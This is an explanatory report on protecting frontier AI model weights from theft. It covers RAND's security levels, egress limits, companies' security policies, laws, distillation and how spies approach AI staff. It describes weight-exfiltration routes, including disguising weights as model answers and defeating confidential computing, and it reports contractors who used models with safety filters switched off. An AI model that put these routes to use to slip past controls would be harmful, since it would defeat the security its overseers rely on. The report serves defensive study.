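Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. RAND generally placed a protective measure at the lowest level where the matching attacker could feasibly use the attack method it blocks. For example, if an armed break-in were feasible for OC4 but not for OC3, extra guards would first appear at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the levels with the experts' help.

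A company gets most of SL1 by using a modern cloud service sensibly, which means encrypting the weights, recording who opens them and requiring more than a password to log in.

At SL2, a company applies good security practice everywhere. It keeps weights off laptops, gives staff physical security keys and pays outsiders to test its defences. It also reports severe breaches to law enforcement. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to law enforcement, although its executives might say that the breach was not severe. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks.

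SL3 includes protections against theft by employees. Researchers can use the weights only in ways that make copying them difficult, such as through software that returns the model's answers but not the weights. No more than 20 people can make copies. A second authorised person must approve changes to sensitive code. The company checks everyone's background, screens people with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. In almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND.

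SL4 is designed for an attacker who knows many software flaws that nobody else has found, so it relies more on hardware. The weights sit on separate machines, and the cables out of them can carry only limited data. Staff cannot bring phones near these machines. The company needs four independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail, and about 100 security staff.

SL5 requires a company to disconnect the weights from outside networks except where a product needs them, add armed guards and use eight independent layers of security. No one may work with the system alone. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements, intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

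### Why insiders share a grade with criminal syndicates

RAND puts a disgruntled researcher and a gang of ten professional hackers in the same grade because a company has to invest about as much to stop either one. The researcher has far less money and skill but already has access to systems that the gang would spend months trying to reach. The measures needed to stop each only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. Defences against insiders also help against hackers who have stolen an employee's login, since the company's computers cannot easily distinguish them from the real employee.

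The grade covers insiders acting with their own resources. An insider backed by a state can be much more dangerous. RAND's grades are cumulative, so an OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can. The OC4 attacker's 100 people also include specialists in recruiting human sources. The company should therefore grade the whole operation, not just the employee. It may not be able to tell whether a state is backing an insider, and the employee may not know either, because a recruiter can pretend to work for a company or a cause the employee likes.

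State-backed operations are not always sophisticated. Ali Alzabarah, the engineer accused of spying on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia, allegedly just looked up accounts that his job let him see. Some SL3 measures, such as limiting who can see sensitive data, might have stopped him. OC4 describes the capabilities a state can use if the simple approach fails.

### A lone employee and an employee run by a state

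Suppose an engineer decides to steal a one-terabyte model and start her own company. She belongs in OC3, so her employer needs SL3. For that level, RAND suggests, among other measures, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A company might approve at most 50 researchers and let each take out one gigabyte a month. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. At one gigabyte a month, the engineer would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes. She could try to weaken the limit by changing the code, but a colleague would have to approve the change.

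If an intelligence service directs the same engineer as part of a standard operation, the threat is OC4 and calls for SL4. The service could recruit the colleague who approves her code, or hack his account. With control of ten researchers' accounts, it could take the 100 gigabytes in ten months if nobody noticed. At SL4, a hardware limit applies to all the accounts combined. RAND's example is 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes here, so the theft would take two years no matter how many accounts the service controlled. Code changes would also wait at least 24 hours so that more people could object. The company would monitor employees with direct access to the weights, if possible with help from counterintelligence agencies.

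If the model were among that state's top few priorities, the operation would be OC5 and the company would need SL5. The engineer could then never be alone with the system, and she would receive protection against threats and extortion.

### What the framework leaves uncertain

RAND's scores are expert judgements. Nobody has measured how often these attacks succeed against AI companies, and doing so would be difficult because most state operations never become public. Expert opinion is also least reliable where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no defence would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some called very useful and others called ineffective and harmful to research. Some wanted to reduce the number of people with access to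 the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible.

The definitions are also vague about probability. An SL2 system can "likely" stop most OC2 attacks, but RAND does not say how likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this criticism of a company that promised security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The probability matters because a system can face many attempts. If a defence stops 90 per cent of attacks and ten attackers each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

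RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a pass-or-fail standard. Companies have since used them in their own safety policies, sometimes loosely.

The framework also covers only the theft of weights. It does not address sabotage of a model or try to protect source code, training data or algorithmic insights for their own sake. An egress limit, for example, would not stop someone from taking a short description of a training method. The hacker who read OpenAI's messages in 2023 took this kind of information, which RAND did not cover in detail until its 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

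## How companies guard model weights, 2025 and 2026

A company cannot keep its model weights locked away, because its chips have to read them every time a customer asks a question and its researchers need to test and change the models. Every use gives a thief another possible way in, so companies combine several defences, each of which stops some thieves but not others.

### Defences around the file

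One of the cheapest steps is to keep fewer copies, since every copy needs its own protection and a thief needs only one. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Copies held by customers are also a risk. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. A company that serves users from several data centres will always have several copies.

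Access lists limit which people and programs can open the remaining copies. They keep out employees whose jobs have nothing to do with weights, and hackers who have stolen those employees' logins, but they do not stop someone who is on the list. Companies can shorten the list by giving researchers tools that run a model without letting them open the file. Anthropic said in October 2024 that it planned to do this.

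A stolen password is less useful if the login also requires a physical security key, a small device that an employee plugs into a computer. The key responds only to the genuine login page, and an employee cannot read out its secret over the phone, as some Twitter staff did with their passwords in 2020. But a key does not stop an insider who already has one, or malicious software that waits on an employee's laptop until the login is complete and then acts in the employee's name.

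Two-person control is meant to stop that insider. Suppose, as an invented example, that one employee in 200 would help a thief. If opening the weights takes two people and the system picks the second at random, the chance that both would help is one in 40,000. The protection is much weaker if the thief can choose the second person, hack that person's account, or find a colleague willing to do a favor, like the intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge.

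Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. However, the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on the same machine may then be able to copy them. Confidential computing protects the weights during use by keeping them encrypted until they reach a sealed-off part of the processor. That part must first use a secret built in at the factory to prove that it is genuine and running approved software. The machine's owner, who may be a cloud provider, cannot read what is inside.

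Today's products do not fully deliver this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with access to a server could defeat several of these protections with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker might also extract data by combining operations that are each permitted.

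Logs can reveal a theft in progress or help investigators afterwards, but they do not block anything. Their volume can make them hard to monitor, as Google found with its six million events a day. Anthropic's 2024 plan included planting fake model weights on its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake, so an alarm from one deserves immediate attention. Companies also have to keep logs long enough. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* suggests keeping camera footage and entry records for computing facilities for 90 days. If Google had kept its network records for only 90 days, it could not have found Ding's main uploads, because the last one was almost eight months old when Google looked.

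The most drastic defence is to disconnect the computers that hold the weights from the internet and from the company's ordinary network. A hacker abroad would then need an insider, a tampered machine, or a storage device that someone carries in. The Stuxnet software is thought to have reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant on such a device. But isolation slows ordinary work, and a fully isolated model cannot answer customers.

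### How fast a model can leave

Egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a network, are unusual because they work the same way against a hacker, an employee and a malicious program. They slow theft because model weights are large files. Copying out one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but a little over nine days at 10 megabits a second.

The table also shows the time for a compressed copy a tenth of the size. The last row is RAND's hardware limit of 5 per cent of the file a year, or about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem.

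| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 2 years |

A nine-day delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer in that time. A limit of 10 megabits a second would therefore need good monitoring, especially against a thief willing to settle for the compressed copy. RAND's limit would delay a thief for two years even without monitoring. The limit should also be set in hardware or controlled by people who cannot read the weights, because otherwise an intruder with enough access could raise it.

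Text takes up little space, so a company can answer many customers under a tight limit on outgoing data. Ten megabits a second is enough for roughly 200,000 English words a second. Such limits are less effective for very popular products. If a service sends out 100 billion words a day, or about 600 gigabytes, a thief who could disguise weights as answers and use 1 per cent of that traffic would have a 100-gigabyte copy in 17 days, without any unusual increase in outgoing data.

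Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on the system serving customers and checks that the answers come from a particular set of weights, according to the company's safety roadmap of October 2026. Anthropic has also begun adding digital signatures to all the model text moving through its internal systems to detect changes. The signatures have so far caught one harmless fault.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

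In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model might help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters that block such requests.

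Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. About 5.2 per cent of employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the company's minimum of 5 per cent.

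Anthropic thought most of these measures were good practice borrowed from other careful companies, but considered its egress limits more experimental. It called them preliminary in 2025 and did not publish the numbers. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being caught, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Setting up the limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

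The standard is meant to protect weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, activists, most employees, and state hackers who attack many targets at once with known methods. It does not cover state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, the roughly ten non-state groups with similar abilities, insiders working for a state, or any "sophisticated" insider.

Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access to the systems that process model weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has no access, while a sophisticated insider has access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore excludes the employees who could most easily take the weights, even if they act alone and have no training in espionage. Two-person control still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough.

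Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In its change log, the company says the previous wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" and calls the new wording a minor revision. The change is more significant than that, because RAND's SL3 is meant to stop employees with access to the weights who act alone. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3, despite the similar names.

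Amazon and Google also run Claude in their data centres, so some people with physical access to the machines do not work for Anthropic. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but outsiders cannot check how well the controls work.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the earlier version, if a model reached a certain level of danger, the company had to strengthen its safeguards to match, whatever its competitors did. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

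Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large, first-rate research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary until it has a strong case that catastrophic risks are contained, but only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a model that can automate AI research.

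Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards, it would fall behind and less careful developers would set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing development than to securing weights. If Anthropic has the best model, securing it keeps that model from thieves even if every competitor is careless. But if a competitor's model is nearly as good and much easier to steal, Anthropic's extra spending might do little more than lead thieves to target that competitor instead.

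Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows how difficult the higher levels are to reach. In May 2026 it was sceptical that such networks would be practical within one or two years, when it thought very powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security, but without matching physical security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. Anthropic now plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future".

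The company has also given itself until 1 July 2027 to make a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list, most of them secret. It wants central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees or by other AI systems. It thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, so the models that most need protection might arrive before the July deadline.

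An incident in 2026 showed that people can misuse a model without taking its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. As in Ding's case, an outsider raised the alarm. Anthropic received the tip in April and contained the incident within 90 minutes.

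### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published less detail. In its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, it said it protected model weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring, and had a programme for insider risk. It did not say how much data could leave its systems or how many people had access to the weights.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security over the previous year, and had moved faster after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI reportedly blocked its systems from connecting to the internet unless someone had approved the connection, kept some of its technology on offline computers, installed fingerprint checks on certain rooms, hired more security staff, and strengthened physical security at its data centres. Blocking connections by default helps against hackers because their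 malicious software cannot easily send anything out, but it does less against an employee who is allowed to approve a connection.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help someone cause mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argued that such measures lose much of their value if other developers do not adopt them.

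Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, criticized Google and OpenAI in a 2025 essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He objected that SL2 would not protect Google's models from criminal syndicates or insiders, even when a model could help cause mass casualties. He also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. His criticism of Google is fair as applied to weapons, but it leaves out the higher levels the company recommended for models that speed up research. His criticism of OpenAI concerns what the company had promised, and its actual security may go further.

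He argued that competition alone will not produce enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft SL5 standard in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard is meant to let a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it needs to. The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk, and adds AI-specific instructions to an existing US government catalogue of security measures. It is voluntary and incomplete. It starts with measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others for later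 versions.

Under the standard, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connections. The weights are kept in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network. Only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed can run in an enclave, so programmers cannot write and try out code there. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to hold even if every other defence fails. Each enclave occupies a single site, and staff must carry any data above the limit to another site on encrypted storage devices.

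This could be a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several data centres, since the sites normally have to exchange large amounts of data. The paper suggests that some kinds of training might need only one exchange a day, but describes this idea as speculative. It also raises the question of whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the couriers.

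Buildings take a long time because ordinary offices are hard to convert. The rooms follow rules for US intelligence facilities, which require soundproof walls and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. The rules also ban phones, cameras, microphones, and any windows that safety codes don't require. A company could keep a research office in San Francisco on the protected network, but the office would have to meet the same rules as the data centre.

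The standard calls for AI chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt everything they send to one another, run only approved code and resist tampering. Such chips take a long time to obtain because designers have to build these features in before a factory makes the chip. An AI company that asks for them after the design is finished will have to wait for a later generation, and may have little influence over the supplier.

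The workforce rules divide jobs into five tiers by what each person can access. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. People in the third tier must report foreign contacts, those in the fourth must give notice of travel, and those in the fifth accept restrictions after they leave the company. California's ban on most non-compete agreements would probably limit what those restrictions could include.

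Only people in the top tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Every computer on the network has to be in such a room, so the rule, read literally, means that hundreds of researchers would need either a constant escort or the highest clearance, which is meant for the few people who look after the weights. A later draft will presumably have to relax this rule or explain how to staff it. The drafters also doubt that a private company's checks can be thorough enough without government help.

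### How secure the companies are

Outsiders know little about how companies guard model weights, because describing the defences fully would help attackers. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. She stressed that this was her own impression. She worked with the companies' security staff, so she had better information than most, but the estimate was not based on an audit and is now a year and a half old.

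There is more agreement about the top security level, SL5. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. Both Nevo and the Task Force want more spending on SL5, but the companies' own documents support their assessment. Anthropic excludes targeted state attacks from the threats ASL-3 is meant to stop, and is still testing whether it can work on an isolated network.

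No known court case or company disclosure establishes that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed. The best-known losses are leaks. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online.

### What the law requires

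California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to deal directly with the security of frontier models. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

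The law does not set a minimum level of security. A company can comply by carrying out a modest plan but risks a penalty if it falls short of an ambitious one, which may discourage detailed promises. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report a theft by a foreign government that studied the model in secret.

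The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Companies that sign the code must say which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code lists suitable measures, including a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, background checks and, where appropriate, confidential computing. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same goals. It must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. The security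 rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, developers send a strong model a large number of questions, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is contentious, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid it in their terms of service.

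The defences described above do not prevent this, because the company sends out the answers on purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer were 1,000 words, the total would be about 100 gigabytes of text, mixed in with the ordinary traffic of a service with a vast number of users. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and said the companies had reached it through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

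Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from other firms, but it did not publish the underlying records. Thirteen million answers would be a substantial set of training material. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek could improve a particular skill but would not account for a whole model's abilities.

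OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling the House committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy in Washington rejected this as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies.

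The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, in material published with a paper in Nature. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them, so its model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, since people post a lot of AI-written text online, but it does not address Anthropic's claim about the deliberate use of fraudulent accounts to question Anthropic's own model.

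Distillation differs from stealing the weights. The copier needs a capable model to start with and enough chips to train it, and the result usually imitates the original best on the kinds of questions the copier asked. It is unclear whether distillation is a crime. Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a civil matter, and a prosecutor bringing a trade-secret case would have to explain how answers sold to the public could be secret.

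AI companies try to limit distillation by checking customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. They also hide most of the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, because it is especially useful for training other models. Each measure can inconvenience honest customers, who may also ask thousands of similar questions and want to see how the model reached its answer.

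## How outsiders approach employees

Even when an AI company guards its model weights well, some employees need access to them, and many more know how the company trains its models. Outsiders can try to approach these employees directly. The evidence of how they do so ranges from criminal convictions to claims by unnamed officials, and very little of it concerns AI companies.

### Online recruiters and paid research

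An approach may begin with a message about work. In a video released in April 2026, Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, discussed what the bureau calls "virtual recruitment". Foreign intelligence officers or their helpers set up an online consulting company with invented staff, then offer a professional a harmless task such as writing a research paper. Later they ask for classified data or an employer's confidential information, according to the law firm Steptoe. Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), a machine-written summary of the video, puts the payment for a paper at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

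The first paper a recruiter pays for may contain no secrets, but it shows the recruiter what the employee knows and gets the employee used to taking the money. AI has made the pretence easier, because recruiters can use it to create staff photographs and a convincing website, and to avoid the clumsy English that used to be a warning sign.

According to the same summary, Rozhavsky said that an unsolicited request for a paper or advice usually comes from a foreign intelligence officer or agent. That is very unlikely to be true for AI researchers, since investors and market-research firms routinely pay specialists for their opinions. An AI company that told its staff to report every such request would get many false alarms.

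In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued their first joint bulletin of this kind. It warned of thousands of job adverts from Chinese military intelligence, whose officers pose as recruiters and consultants for front companies outside China, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The bulletin mainly concerns government and military staff, but it also mentions anyone with access to "privileged information", as Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) reported. That phrase is broad enough to include an AI engineer. China called the accusations "entirely fabricated", according to Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China’s spy recruiting efforts*.

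The same month, the FBI seized 13 websites belonging to fake consultancies and non-profit groups. According to the Justice Department's summary of the sworn statement behind the seizures, the people running the sites had advertised jobs such as "Senior Analyst" since November 2023 on hiring platforms, including Wellfound, which many start-ups use. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, had applicants sign confidentiality agreements, and pressed them for "insider" information. They sought current and former holders of US security clearances, not AI staff. They denied that any foreign government was involved.

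The seizures did not end the problem. Within weeks, the Washington think tank FDD found a wider network of suspicious consulting sites, described in *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026). Such sites are not proof of espionage, since a bad consultancy can look much like a fake one.

The best court record of an approach through expert work is from an older case, that of Yanjun Xu, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security who wanted jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) describes how an official at a Chinese university contacted a GE engineer on LinkedIn, invited him to give a talk, and asked him to cover highly technical topics. The invitation carried the official's name but came from an email account Xu controlled. The official then introduced Xu as a member of a provincial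 science association. By early 2018 Xu was asking the engineer to copy a directory of his company's files to a hard drive and bring it to a meeting in Europe. Police arrested Xu when he arrived in Belgium, and an American jury later convicted him.

The engineer could have accepted the talk in good faith. The request for the file directory was much harder to explain, and it came only after months of friendly contact.

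### Investors, contests and talent programmes

Founders have to describe their technology to raise money, and a foreign government can exploit this. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware* reports that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center has warned start-ups about international pitch competitions with Chinese backers, because entrants often have to hand over intellectual property and personal information. The closest evidence from an AI prosecution is the argument at Linwei Ding's trial that he uploaded more Google documents when Chinese investors asked for technical details, although Ding had approached those investors himself.

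Court records document Chinese talent programmes much better. The best known, Thousand Talents, began in 2008, and by 2019 about 600 of its recruits worked for American companies, according to a New York Times report that Tromblay cites. After American investigators began to examine the programme, China took the list of members off the internet. Tromblay says that China replaced Thousand Talents with a national plan for recruiting "high-end" foreign experts, aimed at people in senior positions at well-known companies.

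Joining a talent programme is not in itself a crime, but applicants have to show what they can do, and their best evidence may belong to their employer. Yu Long, who worked at an American aerospace research centre, applied to Thousand Talents in 2013. The programme asked him for documents to support his claims, including material from his job. Agents arrested him in 2014 after he tried to fly to China with confidential documents about fighter-jet engines, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets.

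A recent Bay Area case also involved talent programmes. Chenguang Gong, an engineer from San Jose, applied to several of them while working for American technology companies. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received nearly four years in prison. Justice Department prosecutors told the judge that the theft followed a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. Gong's case concerned sensors and military chips, not AI models.

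### Friendship and the Ministry of State Security case

Some recruiters begin with friendship and ask for nothing at first, as Egor Kriuchkov did with the Tesla worker in 2020.

Federal prosecutors in San Francisco alleged a slower operation in June 2025, when they charged two Chinese citizens, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, with acting as unregistered agents of the Ministry of State Security. The targets were in the US Navy, and the complaint does not accuse the men of approaching any AI company. The Justice Department (2025) stressed that a complaint contains only allegations.

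Prosecutors say Lai recruited Chen, a legal permanent resident who lived in Oregon, in about 2021. In January 2022, while both were in Guangzhou, they allegedly arranged for people in the United States to leave a backpack containing at least $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre in Livermore, about 45 miles east of San Francisco. The money was payment for national security information that the ministry had already received. ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people with security clearances, reported that the recipient was a US government employee and that Chen's wife made the delivery. The Justice Department did not connect the payment to the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore.

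Chen then allegedly looked for more people to recruit. He contacted a Navy employee over social media in 2022, and by 2025 they were close enough that the employee arranged a tour of an aircraft carrier for him. Chen passed information about the employee to the ministry. At a Navy recruitment centre in Southern California, he photographed a noticeboard that listed new recruits' names and home towns. Most had given their home town as "China". The ministry allegedly told Chen what to say about payment, which Navy jobs recruits should seek, and how to avoid being caught. Lai brought him a phone for contacting the ministry, and Chen met its officers twice in Guangzhou.

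If the complaint is accurate, the intelligence officers could stay in China because the Navy employee only had to meet a friendly man from Oregon. An intelligence service could use the same steps against an AI company. It would not need to photograph a noticeboard, because many engineers list their employer, job and university on LinkedIn.

### Romance

Stories about seduction became popular in October 2025, after The Times of London reported that China and Russia were using "sex warfare" against American technology workers. The newspaper cited an unnamed former counterintelligence officer, who described a Russian operative who had married an American aerospace employee and spied for years. James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting told the newspaper that he was getting many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women, and that two Chinese women had tried to enter a conference on investment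 risks without an invitation, according to TechSpot. He did not show who had sent the requests, and ordinary fraudsters also use attractive profile pictures. Pamir advises clients on risks from China, so it benefits commercially when companies worry about them.

Romance has led to at least one conviction for leaking secrets. Benjamin Bishop, a former US Army officer working for a defence contractor, admitted emailing classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese woman he was in a relationship with. In 2014 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Justice Department did not establish that she worked for an intelligence service, according to Outlook India's *The Spy Game Behind The Nvidia Scandal*.

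Some outsiders approach employees with job offers. According to a US federal indictment, the chief executive of an early-stage Chinese technology company emailed Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in June 2022 and offered to make him chief technology officer at a monthly salary of about $14,800, plus a bonus and company stock. The indictment alleges that Ding had begun copying confidential Google files to a personal account the month before. The files included information about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputing data centers.

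On 24 November, intelligence officials told congressional staff they had no evidence that China had directed her to spy on him. They said the Ministry of State Security was in contact with her during the affair and had asked her for information, but they had no sign that she had given it anything significant. They described Kang Wei, whom acquaintances called her husband, as a source for the ministry, according to Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. Officials disagreed over whether this made her a spy, partly because Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with their country's security agencies. On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

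Ratcliffe's statement is compatible with the briefing, because someone can have ties to an intelligence service without having been sent to start an affair. Jensen Huang has told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy and did not believe he gave her confidential information. He also said the government never gave him a "defensive briefing", a private warning to someone foreign spies may be targeting, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was spy* (2026). Officials had written a classified memo about the relationship that spring. If his account is right, the government worried about the relationship for months without warning Huang, who could have ended it.

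### Money and threats to relatives

The court records often describe payments, some of them small. Jinchao Wei, a sailor based in San Diego, sold defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000. A judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*.

Thomas Pauken, an American who lived in China, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to acting as a foreign agent. He received at least $100,000 for work that included managing other sources. He met potential sources in the United States, gave them laptops and phones, told them what information his contact in China wanted, and passed on their reports. He also sold reports to clients in Wuhan who were interested in technology and wanted him to find an expert to help with hacking, according to the Justice Department's *American Citizen Pleads Guilty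 to Working as an Agent*.

An offer of $12,000 might tempt a cleaner, a contractor or a junior employee in debt, and some of those people can enter offices or use internal systems. Not many senior AI researchers would be tempted, since they can earn that much in a few days.

Threats to relatives are harder to document, and some may never reach a court because an employee with frightened relatives has good reason to keep quiet. Zach Dorfman's account of such threats relies on unnamed former officials. Court evidence shows that China has pressured families for another purpose. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The organisers had flown his elderly father over from China to persuade him.

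### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

An outsider can get someone hired instead of recruiting an existing employee. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, worked for Yanjun Xu, the officer who pursued the GE engineer. Ji supplied background reports on people Xu might recruit, then joined the US Army Reserve. He told an undercover agent that he hoped to get a security clearance and a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. A jury convicted him in 2022. No public court case has shown a foreign government placing an applicant in a frontier AI company.

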